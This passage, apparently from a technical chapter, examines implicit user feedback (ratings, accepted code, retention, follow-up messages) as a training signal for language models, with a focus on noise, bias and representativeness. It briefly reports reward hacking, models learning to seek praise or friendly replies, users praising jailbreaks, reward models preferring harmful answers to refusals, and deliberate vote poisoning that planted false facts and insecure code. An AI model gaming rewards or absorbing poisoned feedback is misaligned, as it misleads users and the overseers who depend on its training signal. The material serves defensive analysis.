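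*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later measured working time by giving 243 programmers 35 minutes of coding tasks, with different models or no AI. Programmers accepted 5% of suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% from the smaller CodeLlama-7b. But those using the larger model, through suggestions or chat, took 64 seconds less per task than the 400-second average of people without AI, while those using the smaller one took 10 seconds more. Accepted suggestions from the larger model also stayed in the code more often over the next minute. Neither the gap in acceptance nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant, so the results only weakly suggest that acceptance rates can rank two models in the wrong order.

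The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about persistence. Ziegler and colleagues compared users of one model and found that people who accept more suggestions feel more productive. Mozannar and colleagues compared models by how fast people worked with them, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before training on a signal. They also describe programmers who accept a suggestion just to read it with proper formatting, then delete it. Programmers may also keep a suggestion simply because fixing it would take more effort than leaving it, such as a working thirty-line function with clumsy variable names.

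According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the characters that users accept and keep, along with several other measures. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead produced long completions with too many comments, until GitHub penalized them.

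Whether code survives for days or months is also an imperfect signal of its quality. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit. The share rose to 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Those commits also introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival may reflect better code or less scrutiny. Given the security figures, less scrutiny is at least as plausible, and training on survival alone would favor code from the users who check it least.

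How long code survives after a commit depends a good deal on the surrounding project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. It also found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors than the code itself of whether someone would modify the agents' code. Bad code can last for years if nobody works on the file, and a growing product can require weekly changes to good code.

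The result also depends on how researchers analyse the data. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reanalysed these projects in 88 ways. When the analysis treated every line as independent, people modified code from the autonomous agent Devin sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That number fell to three when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, the choice of method generally changed the size of the difference but not its direction. A company that rewards a model for each surviving line would face the same problem, because one large deletion could look like hundreds of separate complaints.

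### Completed tasks

An outcome signal records whether the user got what they wanted, such as whether the tests pass, the customer finds the product, or the support case stays closed. It can take minutes or weeks to arrive, depending on the task.

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was an early comparison of such a signal with ratings. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let users rate them with one to five stars. The team had 148,000 ratings for 69,412 titles, half of which had five stars. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The experts barely agreed with each other either, so the task itself was part of the problem. Users may also have been rating the photo, the product or their experience of the purchase.

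The team's other source was search data. When a Spanish-speaking user typed a query and clicked on a translated title, eBay stored both, and the team scored the title by how well its words matched the query. For instance, someone who searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) clicked on a title that called the lock a *cerradura*, so the match was only partial. After filtering, 164,065 records remained. Training on the star ratings brought no significant improvement, but training on the search data improved both the match with queries and a standard measure of translation quality. These were small translation models from 2018, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the reason for it still holds. The query showed which words a real buyer used before seeing the translation, while the click alone would have shown little.

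Task completion can be too coarse a measure. In *The RealHumanEval*, no model significantly changed how many tasks people finished in 35 minutes, although some changed how long each task took. Users also complete tasks despite bad answers, and a faulty program can pass weak tests.

Sessions missing from the data may matter even more. An LLM judge (a language model used to score responses) gave the SWE-chat sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero.

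### Return visits

A company can also log whether a user comes back. Almost every user produces this signal, but only once in each period, and the company has to wait for it. Meta used it to choose between the faster signals. Han and colleagues counted new users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event, to see how first-day reactions predicted retention. They controlled for several other factors, including the number of prompts and the use of image generation on the first day.

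| First-day reaction | Odds ratio for a rise of 10 percentage points | If 50% would otherwise return |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 51.9% return |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 51.2% return |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 48.2% return |

All three effects were statistically significant, and Meta chose hearts because they had the strongest positive effect. But the effects are small. Only 0.1% of messages receive a heart, and even a very large increase of ten percentage points is associated with just two more returning users per hundred.

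The regression also can't show that better answers brought people back. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 fans and 1,000 people who are just trying it out. The fans give hearts freely, and 60% of them return. The others never give hearts, and 40% of them return. Hearts would then predict return visits even if no answer affected whether anyone returned. Controlling for the number of prompts removes some of the difference between the groups, but not differences in temperament or in what people use the chatbot for. Someone looking for company is more likely to give hearts than someone checking a tax rule, and may well be more likely to return.

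The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if a company trained its model to attract more hearts. When Meta later did this, the model began to say goodbye more often, which pleased some users but gave them little reason to come back. To learn whether a change in the answers causes people to return, a company has to randomly assign users to the old and new versions.

Even a proven effect on return visits would not show that users benefited. People may stop returning because their problem is solved, or return every day because their program keeps failing. Employees return because their company bought the tool. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between users' average sentiment over four weeks and whether they used Cider Chat in the next four. They call retention a lagging signal that shows a user was dissatisfied but not why.

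### Fast signals and slow ones

The signals that come closest to showing whether an answer helped usually arrive late and in small numbers. This causes two problems for training.

Retention is difficult to use as a training signal because it doesn't show which answers influenced a user's decision to stay or leave. Cider Chat's users averaged about 97 turns in nine weeks, or about 43 in four weeks at that rate. If a user leaves after four weeks, the developer has one signal for about 43 answers, most of which had nothing to do with the decision. Han and colleagues also caution that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder for a reward model to predict.

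The other problem is that the model changes in the meantime. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release an update of its coding model as often as every five hours, using feedback that arrives within an hour. At that pace, a record of whether code survived for two weeks would be about a model 67 versions old. Two weeks is also a short time in which to judge whether code survives. In the data that Rahman and colleagues analysed, people modified about 10% of human-written lines within 14 days but 34.5% by the end of 2025, at least five months after the code was merged.

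Fast signals avoid both problems but are easier to raise without helping anyone, as with the suggestions cut in half. The usual compromise is to train on a fast signal and check it against a slow one. If a new version raises acceptance but people take just as long to do their work, the company should stop trusting acceptance. Jackson and colleagues expect the balance to shift as agents take on longer tasks, because users will react less often but will judge finished work.

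| Signal | How often it occurs | Delay | Meant to measure | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and emoji | Hearts on 0.1% of Meta AI messages, thumbs on 0.6% of Cider Chat turns | Seconds | Satisfaction with one answer | Warm tone, the topic, saying goodbye |
| Follow-up message | Feeling in 8% of Cider Chat turns, pushback after 46% of SWE-chat prompts | Seconds to an hour | Whether the answer met the request | A new idea, a bad mood, a pasted error |
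| Regeneration request | Varies with the product | Seconds | Dissatisfaction with the first answer | Wanting several options, a lost connection |
| Edit to the output | Only where people work inside the product | Minutes to days | What the answer should have been | Personal taste, house style, changed plans |
| Accepted suggestion | 27% of Copilot suggestions in 2022 | Seconds | Immediate usefulness | Short and obvious code, wanting to see it formatted |
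| Surviving code | 59% of agents' code reached a commit in SWE-chat | Hours to months | Lasting usefulness | Careless review, a file nobody opens |
| Completed task | Only where the product can see the result | Minutes to weeks | Whether the user got what they needed | An easy task, the user's own work, weak tests |
| Return visit | Once per user in each period | Weeks | Long-term satisfaction | Habit, an employer's choice, an unsolved problem |

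### A choice for a coding assistant

Suppose a company's coding agent has 2,000 users who each make 20 requests per working day, or 40,000 in all, and half of the requests produce code. At Cider Chat's rate, the company would receive about 240 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings a day. At SWE-chat's rate, users would push back about 18,000 times a day. Recording whether each user returned would provide 2,000 data points every two weeks, one for every 200 answers.

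Thumbs ratings are too rare here to be the main training signal, and return visits are too hard to attribute to any one answer. The company could reasonably combine three records for each piece of code: whether the user committed it, whether the project's tests passed afterwards, and what the user wrote next. It could count the code as good if the user opened the changed file and committed it, the tests passed, and the user sent no correction within a day. It could count the code as bad if it broke a test or the user described a fault in it. It should leave out code that users committed without opening or deleted without explanation, because their reasons are unknown.

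This rule covers only requests that produce code. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts), and in a quarter of sessions people wrote all the committed code themselves. When a request produces no code, the company has only the follow-up messages and a few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It can use the ratings on requests that do produce code to check whether the rule agrees with what users say, and keep two-week survival and return visits for comparing whole versions of the model.

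Waiting a day slows the process somewhat, but it would catch a fault like the one in the photo program. A developer reads the program, commits it and sees the tests pass, because the test photos happen to have matching dates. The next morning, they write that their own photos have the wrong dates. A company that recorded only acceptance would train its model to write the same program again.

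## Extracting feedback from conversations and measuring its noise

Under the rule for the coding assistant, code counts as good only if the user sends no correction within a day. A company that adopts this rule has to identify the corrections, but nobody can read the replies to 40,000 requests a day. Developers therefore use a language model for most of the reading, and its mistakes end up in the training data.

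Researchers usually pair each response with the user's next message, have a model classify that message, filter out unclear or misleading cases, and check a sample by hand.

### Pairing and classifying messages

A conversation with five user messages gives four pairs of a response and the user's next message, because the first message isn't a reaction to anything and the user didn't reply to the last response. Pairing assumes that the user is talking about the latest response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, make this assumption but acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. If a user asks for a program to rename photos, then asks how to back up the folder, and then writes "The dates are wrong", the complaint about the program counts against the backup instructions.

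To classify the messages, many researchers use five classes that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) set out in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. Here they are with possible replies to the photo program:

| Class | Example | What it suggests about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Name each photo after the day I took it." | It missed the request |
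| Make aware with correction | "No, use the date stored in the photo, not the date of the file." | It was wrong, and this is how to fix it |
| Make aware without correction | "That's wrong." | It was wrong |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure this reads the right date?" | It was on the right track but left something out |
| Positive feedback | "Thanks, that worked!" | It was good |

One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations of more than one turn in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Removing those that were offensive or not in English left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases between them: 37 rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction and nine expressions of praise. Users therefore said outright that the answer was wrong in fewer than a third of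 the cases.

A rephrased request can also provide a comparison, but only if the second answer is better than the first, which it often isn't. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare chatbots' answers before and after a complaint, taking the complaint into account. The model rated the later answer higher in 74% of cases from WildChat but only 58% from LMSYS, where most of the chatbots were weaker.

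Don-Yehiya and colleagues then gave the five descriptions to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, and asked it to quote each piece of feedback and name its class. A script discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages. In the conversations they had already read, Mixtral marked 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the human annotation. Its precision (the share of marked passages that were right) was 43%, and its recall (the share of the real feedback that it marked) was 58%. It classified only 38 of those 58 passages correctly.

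This method produced 173,859 examples from the whole collection. If its precision stayed the same, the annotator would have agreed with about 75,000 of them. Many of the others are debatable, though. For example, one user said they wanted to know how the chatbot worked, got a short answer, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the annotator thought it was a new question.

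The class descriptions turned out to be necessary. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral to mark any text that showed how satisfied the user was, it marked 693 passages, none of which matched the annotation. It often marked the user's original request, which came before the user had received a response. Asking for a confidence score didn't help either, because Mixtral gave the highest score to more than 96% of the feedback it marked.

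### How reliable the labels are

To know whether a model classifies messages well, a developer first needs to know how well people agree about them. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators judged whether WildChat conversations had completed the user's task. They agreed on 62% of labels but would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so kappa was 0.25. They disagreed mostly about conversations without a real task, such as one where the user just says "Hi".

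People agree more about whether a message contains feedback than about which detailed class the feedback belongs to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.65 for whether a message contains feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and two of them independently labelled about half of this set. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for choosing between positive, negative and none, and 0.60 for the detailed classes.

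They then tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using a prompt with worked examples. On short excerpts selected because they ended in feedback, it recognized 69% of the cases. On whole conversations, its recall fell to 35.9% and its precision was 61.1%.

GPT-4o-mini's precision of 61% was not useful because feedback was so common in this test. The test results imply that 67% of the messages contained feedback, so marking every message would have given a higher precision and missed nothing. Feedback was more common among the messages GPT-4o-mini left unmarked (71%) than among those it marked (61%).

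The paper's figures for how common feedback was are inconsistent. Its count of labelled messages gives 83% (271 of 327), which makes the result look even worse. In the test with positive, negative and no feedback as options, the averages imply only about 25%. GPT-4o-mini's negative labels were right 30% of the time in that test, slightly more often than random guesses. GPT-4o-mini isn't good enough on any of these figures to produce training labels without further filtering. Newer models probably do better, but reports of their precision should also include how common feedback was in the test.

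As with Cider Chat and SWE-chat, the share that counts as feedback depends on the definition. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%) counted as feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with stricter instructions on a larger sample from the same collection and found about 18%. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. GPT-4 marked at least one sign in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. It agreed with human annotators less on dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50) than on satisfaction (0.69), which is a drawback because most feedback is negative.

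High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, since two readers can misjudge a user's feelings in the same way. *Beyond Fluent Responses* avoids this problem by using 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such a response. The researchers scored each method of detecting these messages by its average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 17.8%, GPT-5.1 scored 26%, and the best method, a small model trained on part of the data, scored 33%.

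Some errors came from changes of subject, which GPT-5.1 could mistake for complaints when it also saw the chatbot's response. Other messages contained very little information. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a shop selling Apple Watches, then replied "SHORTER". Comparing each message with the user's previous one raised the score of a method that looks for unusual messages from 20% to 33%. The dataset is small, but it suggests that better classifiers will only partly solve the problem, because dissatisfied users often don't write anything that shows it.

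### Praise for harmful answers and complaints about refusals

A classifier can also identify a user's feedback correctly and still produce a bad label. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random requests, in both LMSYS and WildChat. When they read some of these conversations, they saw that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of the requests were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewards every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

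Peng and colleagues found the reverse problem, with users often complaining when a chatbot rightly refused a request. Fewer than 3% of the responses that Liu and colleagues examined were refusals, so such cases are rare, but they can do a lot of damage if they stay in the data.

Peng and colleagues built a longer pipeline to deal with this. They took English and Chinese conversations from WildChat and removed requests that needed images, tools or outside documents, along with very short exchanges and very long conversations. They then used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. When the researchers checked 200 messages by hand, most of the positive and negative labels were right, and about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

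For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b labeled messages on a five-level scale from clear rejection to clear satisfaction, with instructions to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong. The researchers then relabeled a neutral message as positive if it was close in meaning to a message with positive feedback at most two turns away. This added about 12,310 examples, a 29% increase. They checked 20 of these cases by hand, and 90% supported the relabeling, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

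Next, the team used gpt-oss-120b to look for complaints about justified refusals, and corrected about 572 labels. They discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 examples.

Some of these labels may reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the response rather than the user's. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the model to assess the response's quality and label a good one positive and a poor one negative.

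The WildReward reward models, which were trained on this data, did well on some tests. The larger one, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with a more attractive style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. WildReward was weaker on RewardBench, another common test, with 86.0% against 95.1% for the best, and on a test of human preferences, with 62.5% against 64.6%. Peng and colleagues attribute the RM-Bench result to users' tendency to complain about long, wrong answers. The judgments of gpt-oss-120b may also have contributed. Feedback from ten times as many users produced better reward models when the number of examples stayed the same.

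The team also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. The model wrote new responses during this training, and when it was trained on responses it had written beforehand instead, the average was only 58.6.

To test how well WildReward predicted users' reactions, two of the researchers removed complaints they thought reflected only personal preference, which they treated as noise. That makes sense for a test of general quality, but a company that wants to know whether its answers are too long needs those complaints.

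### Random errors

Suppose users are satisfied with 70% of a model's short answers and 60% of its long ones, and a classifier gets each label wrong with probability $e$, whatever the answer. If the true share of satisfied users is $p$, the share in the labels is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The added $e$ is the same for short and long answers, so it cancels out when the developer compares them, leaving the true difference multiplied by $(1-2e)$. At $e = 0.3$, the labels show 58% for short answers and 54% for long ones. The true ten-point difference has shrunk to four points, but short answers still score higher.

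A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. Because random variation falls with the square root of the number of labels, a developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels for the same certainty:

| Share of labels that are wrong ($e$) | Remaining difference ($1-2e$) | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times as much |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
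| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | No amount is enough |

To compare short and long answers, a conventional statistical test (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) would need about 350 correctly labelled answers of each kind, or about 2,400 at $e = 0.3$. The number needed rises by slightly more than 6.25 times because incorrect labels also bring both shares closer to 50%, where random variation is greatest.

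Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same relationship for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simplified model, their limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. To keep this limit the same when more labels are wrong, $n$ has to grow by $1/(1-2e)^2$.

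They also showed how to correct for label errors when the developer knows the error rate $e$. The corrected loss is $(1-e)$ times the loss for the recorded label, minus $e$ times the loss for the opposite label, all divided by $(1-2e)$. On average, this equals the loss on correct labels. Nobody knows $e$ exactly, so the researchers chose it by testing several values. Without a correction, a model trained with DPO becomes less sure of its preferences. A theorem in *ROPO* (2024) implies that when 30% of labels are wrong, the model learns a true preference of 90% as 66%.

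Classifiers usually make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) covers this case by replacing $(1-2e)$ with

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

In the test where GPT-4o-mini only had to detect feedback, it marked 36% of the messages that contained feedback and 47% of those that didn't. This gives a $J$ of about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

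Experiments with automatically checked answers confirm that training can tolerate a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a model that solved 4.8% of a set of mathematics problems before training and 75.9% afterwards. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, it still reached 72.0%. However, another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that training tolerates random errors, but says that its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots. This omission is serious because user feedback has several such blind spots.

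### Errors that more data does not remove

An error in feedback is systematic if it depends on the properties of the answer. For example, complaints about justified refusals consistently make one kind of good answer look bad.

Suppose that users complain about 80% of justified refusals and 10% of harmful answers. With 100 refusals, a developer can estimate the complaint rate to within about eight percentage points, and with a million to within less than a tenth of a point. The larger dataset shows very precisely that users dislike being refused, but the mistake was to treat their dislike as evidence that the refusal was wrong. In statistical terms, the average squared error of an estimate is

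$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2/n$ is random variation, which shrinks as the number of labels $n$ grows, and $b$ is the systematic error, which stays the same.

A small systematic error can matter a lot. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. If that many labels had been wrong at random, the measured differences would have shrunk by 0.6%, too little to notice. But without this correction, the smaller WildReward model learned to prefer an answer to a refusal whether or not the request was harmful. It preferred a justified refusal to a harmful answer in only 28.5% of cases, down from 90.4% with the correction and well below the 50% expected from guessing. It preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal in 97.0% of cases, up from 72.0%.

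A routine hand check could easily have missed this, because about 73% of random samples of 100 examples would have contained none of the 572. Developers should therefore check separately the groups where they expect systematic errors, such as refusals, praise after a harmful request, and answers on subjects that most users can't judge.

Treating silence as disapproval, as Meta did with hearts, also causes systematic error. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad will therefore underrate conversational replies. Their method estimates separately how likely users are to like an answer and how likely they are to react at all. It worked in their tests, but they simulated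 the missing reactions using datasets with known ratings, so it still needs testing on real users.

Reinforcement learning can make a systematic error worse through reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with arithmetic problems in which researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in normal training. Similarly, a classifier that mistakes every friendly reply from a user for praise could teach a chatbot to seek friendly replies, whether or not it solves the user's problem.

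The best way to find such errors is to compare users' messages with a signal that has different weaknesses. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines simulated users' reactions with a check of whether the agent completed the task. Average results improved, but most of the gain came from telecom support, where the simulated users' replies were informative. Results in some other areas got worse.

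### Deliberately false feedback

Some users give false feedback on purpose, whether as a joke, to promote a product or to spread a false claim. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change a model's answers to everyone else using only prompts and votes. The changes included invented facts and less secure code. This is evidence that training on votes can alter what a model treats as true, as well as its style.

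Deliberate errors are more dangerous than random ones because the attacker chooses where to put them. In a set of a million comparisons, reversing 500 at random would have almost no effect. But if all 500 were about a little-known company with only 100 honest comparisons, five out of six labels on that company would be false, and the model would learn the opposite of what honest users preferred.

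*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tested how trolls who give false labels affect a classifier that separates safe messages from unsafe ones. When half of the contributors were trolls, the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%. Removing all of the trolls' data lowered it to 8%, and the remaining increase was due to having less data. A company could not expect to do better than this, because in practice it has to work out who the trolls are.

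A company can limit how much each account contributes to training. This loses little feedback because most users rarely rate anything, but it doesn't stop someone with many accounts. The company can also compare users' votes with the judgments of trusted annotators, and avoid using votes to settle questions of fact. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes trimming, which reduces the influence of the comparisons that would affect training most. The paper proves limits on the damage that a given number of false labels can do, but only for a simplified kind of model. Trimming can also suppress honest complaints about rare faults, because they can look as unusual as an attack. If only one user has photos from a camera that stores dates in an odd format, their correction may be among the first that the company discards.

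## Checking whose behaviour the data represent

User feedback leaves out many people. A company could discard a correction from someone with an unusual camera. Feedback also misses people who notice wrong dates in an answer and close the window without correcting them, as well as people who have never used a chatbot. Web text has similar gaps, because most people publish little and developers filter out much of it. Before training on either source, a developer needs to know who is missing and whether their data would have changed what the model learned.

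### Who writes the web and which pages survive

Most training text is in English, which has a larger share of that text than of the web. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) report that English makes up 50–60% of web content but about 93% of GPT-3's training text and 90% of Llama 2's. They also compared American and British forms of the same words, such as "color" and "colour". All six of the pretraining corpora they examined favoured the American forms. In C4, a widely used corpus of pages from Common Crawl, the American spelling accounted for 75% of uses on average. Schools and newspapers in India and Nigeria mostly follow British conventions, so this imbalance affects far more people than just those in Britain.

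Filtering narrows the range further. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) shows this for C4, whose developers removed every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. This removed about 42% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English, but only 6% of those it identified as white-aligned English. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on American school newspapers. It gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores didn't match other measures of quality, such as whether a text was factual.

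The problem persists in newer corpora. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, their term for the variety. Its share of documents ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%, and was only 0.0009% in a corpus restricted to educational pages. By their counts, C4's word list cut the number of documents classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%. Thirteen of 16 more recent model-based filters were more likely to remove these texts than texts in mainstream white English.

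The true shares are probably lower still. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents and confirmed features of the variety in fewer than half, at every level of classifier confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The speakers thought 51% of the confirmed texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker, including some companies' marketing posts. Looser filters would therefore keep more text in this variety, but not necessarily much of the everyday speech of the people who use it, which rarely appears online.

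Filters can also affect which people are mentioned in a model's training data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people described as cisgender. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. This figure is rough, because both annotators were linguistics students and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. These results concern the people mentioned in the sentences, who may not have written them.

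The public datasets provide little evidence that user feedback restores some of this variety, even though people everywhere use chatbots. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms made up 76% of the relevant words in 21 post-training datasets, and 81% in those for preferences, rewards and safety. The calculation differs slightly from the one for web text, and many of these datasets contain answers written by models, which may have learned American spelling in pretraining.

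Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to look for cultural content, such as a festival, a local custom or a view on Brexit. They found it in 65% of web documents, 24% of real conversations with chatbots, 18% of prompts in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI-rated answers, and under 1% of examples in a dataset for training reasoning. The web figure is inflated because the team sampled small languages far beyond their share of the corpus. Comparing conversations with UltraFeedback is fairer, since both figures come from users' prompts. The results suggest that real conversations would add some cultural variety to post-training, but less than the web already contains.

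### Who uses the assistant

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on users. It reported that about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July 2025. In the first months after the 2022 launch, around 80% of active users whose names indicated a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 that share had fallen to 48%. Of the messages sent by adults who had given their age, 46% came from users aged 18 to 25.

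The user base has kept broadening. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, and that relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) shows that users under 35 still send the largest share of messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users and finds that those over 35 are gaining share in almost every country.

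English speakers therefore make up a much smaller share of ChatGPT's users than English does of the text that trained GPT-3. ChatGPT's users have also changed since 2023, so old feedback can be unrepresentative of current users even for the same product.

What people ask for varies widely by product and country. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample, whereas they cite a figure of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose study has the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share their full histories for pay. Translation between Urdu and English stood out in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, health in India and Brazil, and self-reflection in Brazil. OpenAI's standard categories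 hide most of these differences, for example by putting questions about symptoms and religious practice under "practical guidance". The participants all did paid online tasks and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries either.

These histories also show that some people use a chatbot far more than others. The median participant had 60 conversations, but the mean was 162. The least active quarter had at most 15 each, so together they account for at most about 2.3% of all conversations. If a company gives every conversation equal weight in training, these people have almost no influence, even though they may be the ones who tried the chatbot and found it unhelpful.

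### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so they mostly rely on the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M collections. Liu and colleagues explain that the two were collected differently. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website people visit to try out and compare models.

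People who want to test a model behave differently from people who need an answer. LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more trick questions and badly defined tasks, while WildChat conversations contain longer, more detailed instructions. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 30 of 34 WildChat users gave feedback in their second message, compared with 43 of 74 LMSYS users. Someone with a report to finish has a reason to ask again after a bad answer, whereas a tester can move on to another riddle when the model fails one.

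WildChat is the better guide to ordinary needs, but its users also chose to share their conversations through an unusual website. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that this skews both collections towards technical users. A public log probably also puts off people with private questions about their health, marriage or employer.

OpenAI used a classifier to detect satisfaction or dissatisfaction in ChatGPT users' next messages, and by July 2025 interactions classified as good were more than four times as common as those classified as bad. In WildChat, by contrast, Peng and colleagues found about 17 negative messages for every positive one. Newer models and different users may each explain part of the gap. Different definitions of good and bad probably matter too, but OpenAI has not published its classifier's prompt, so nobody outside the company can separate these causes. The rate of complaints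 in WildChat is therefore a poor estimate for any other product.

### Whose data a company may use

A company can train only on the data that its terms allow, even from people who use its product and react to its answers. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of training, gave their age as under 18 or weren't logged in, as well as deleted conversations and closed accounts. Their sample also excluded business and education plans. This makes it hard to correct training data by comparing them with the full user population, because the best published description of that population leaves out many of the same people.

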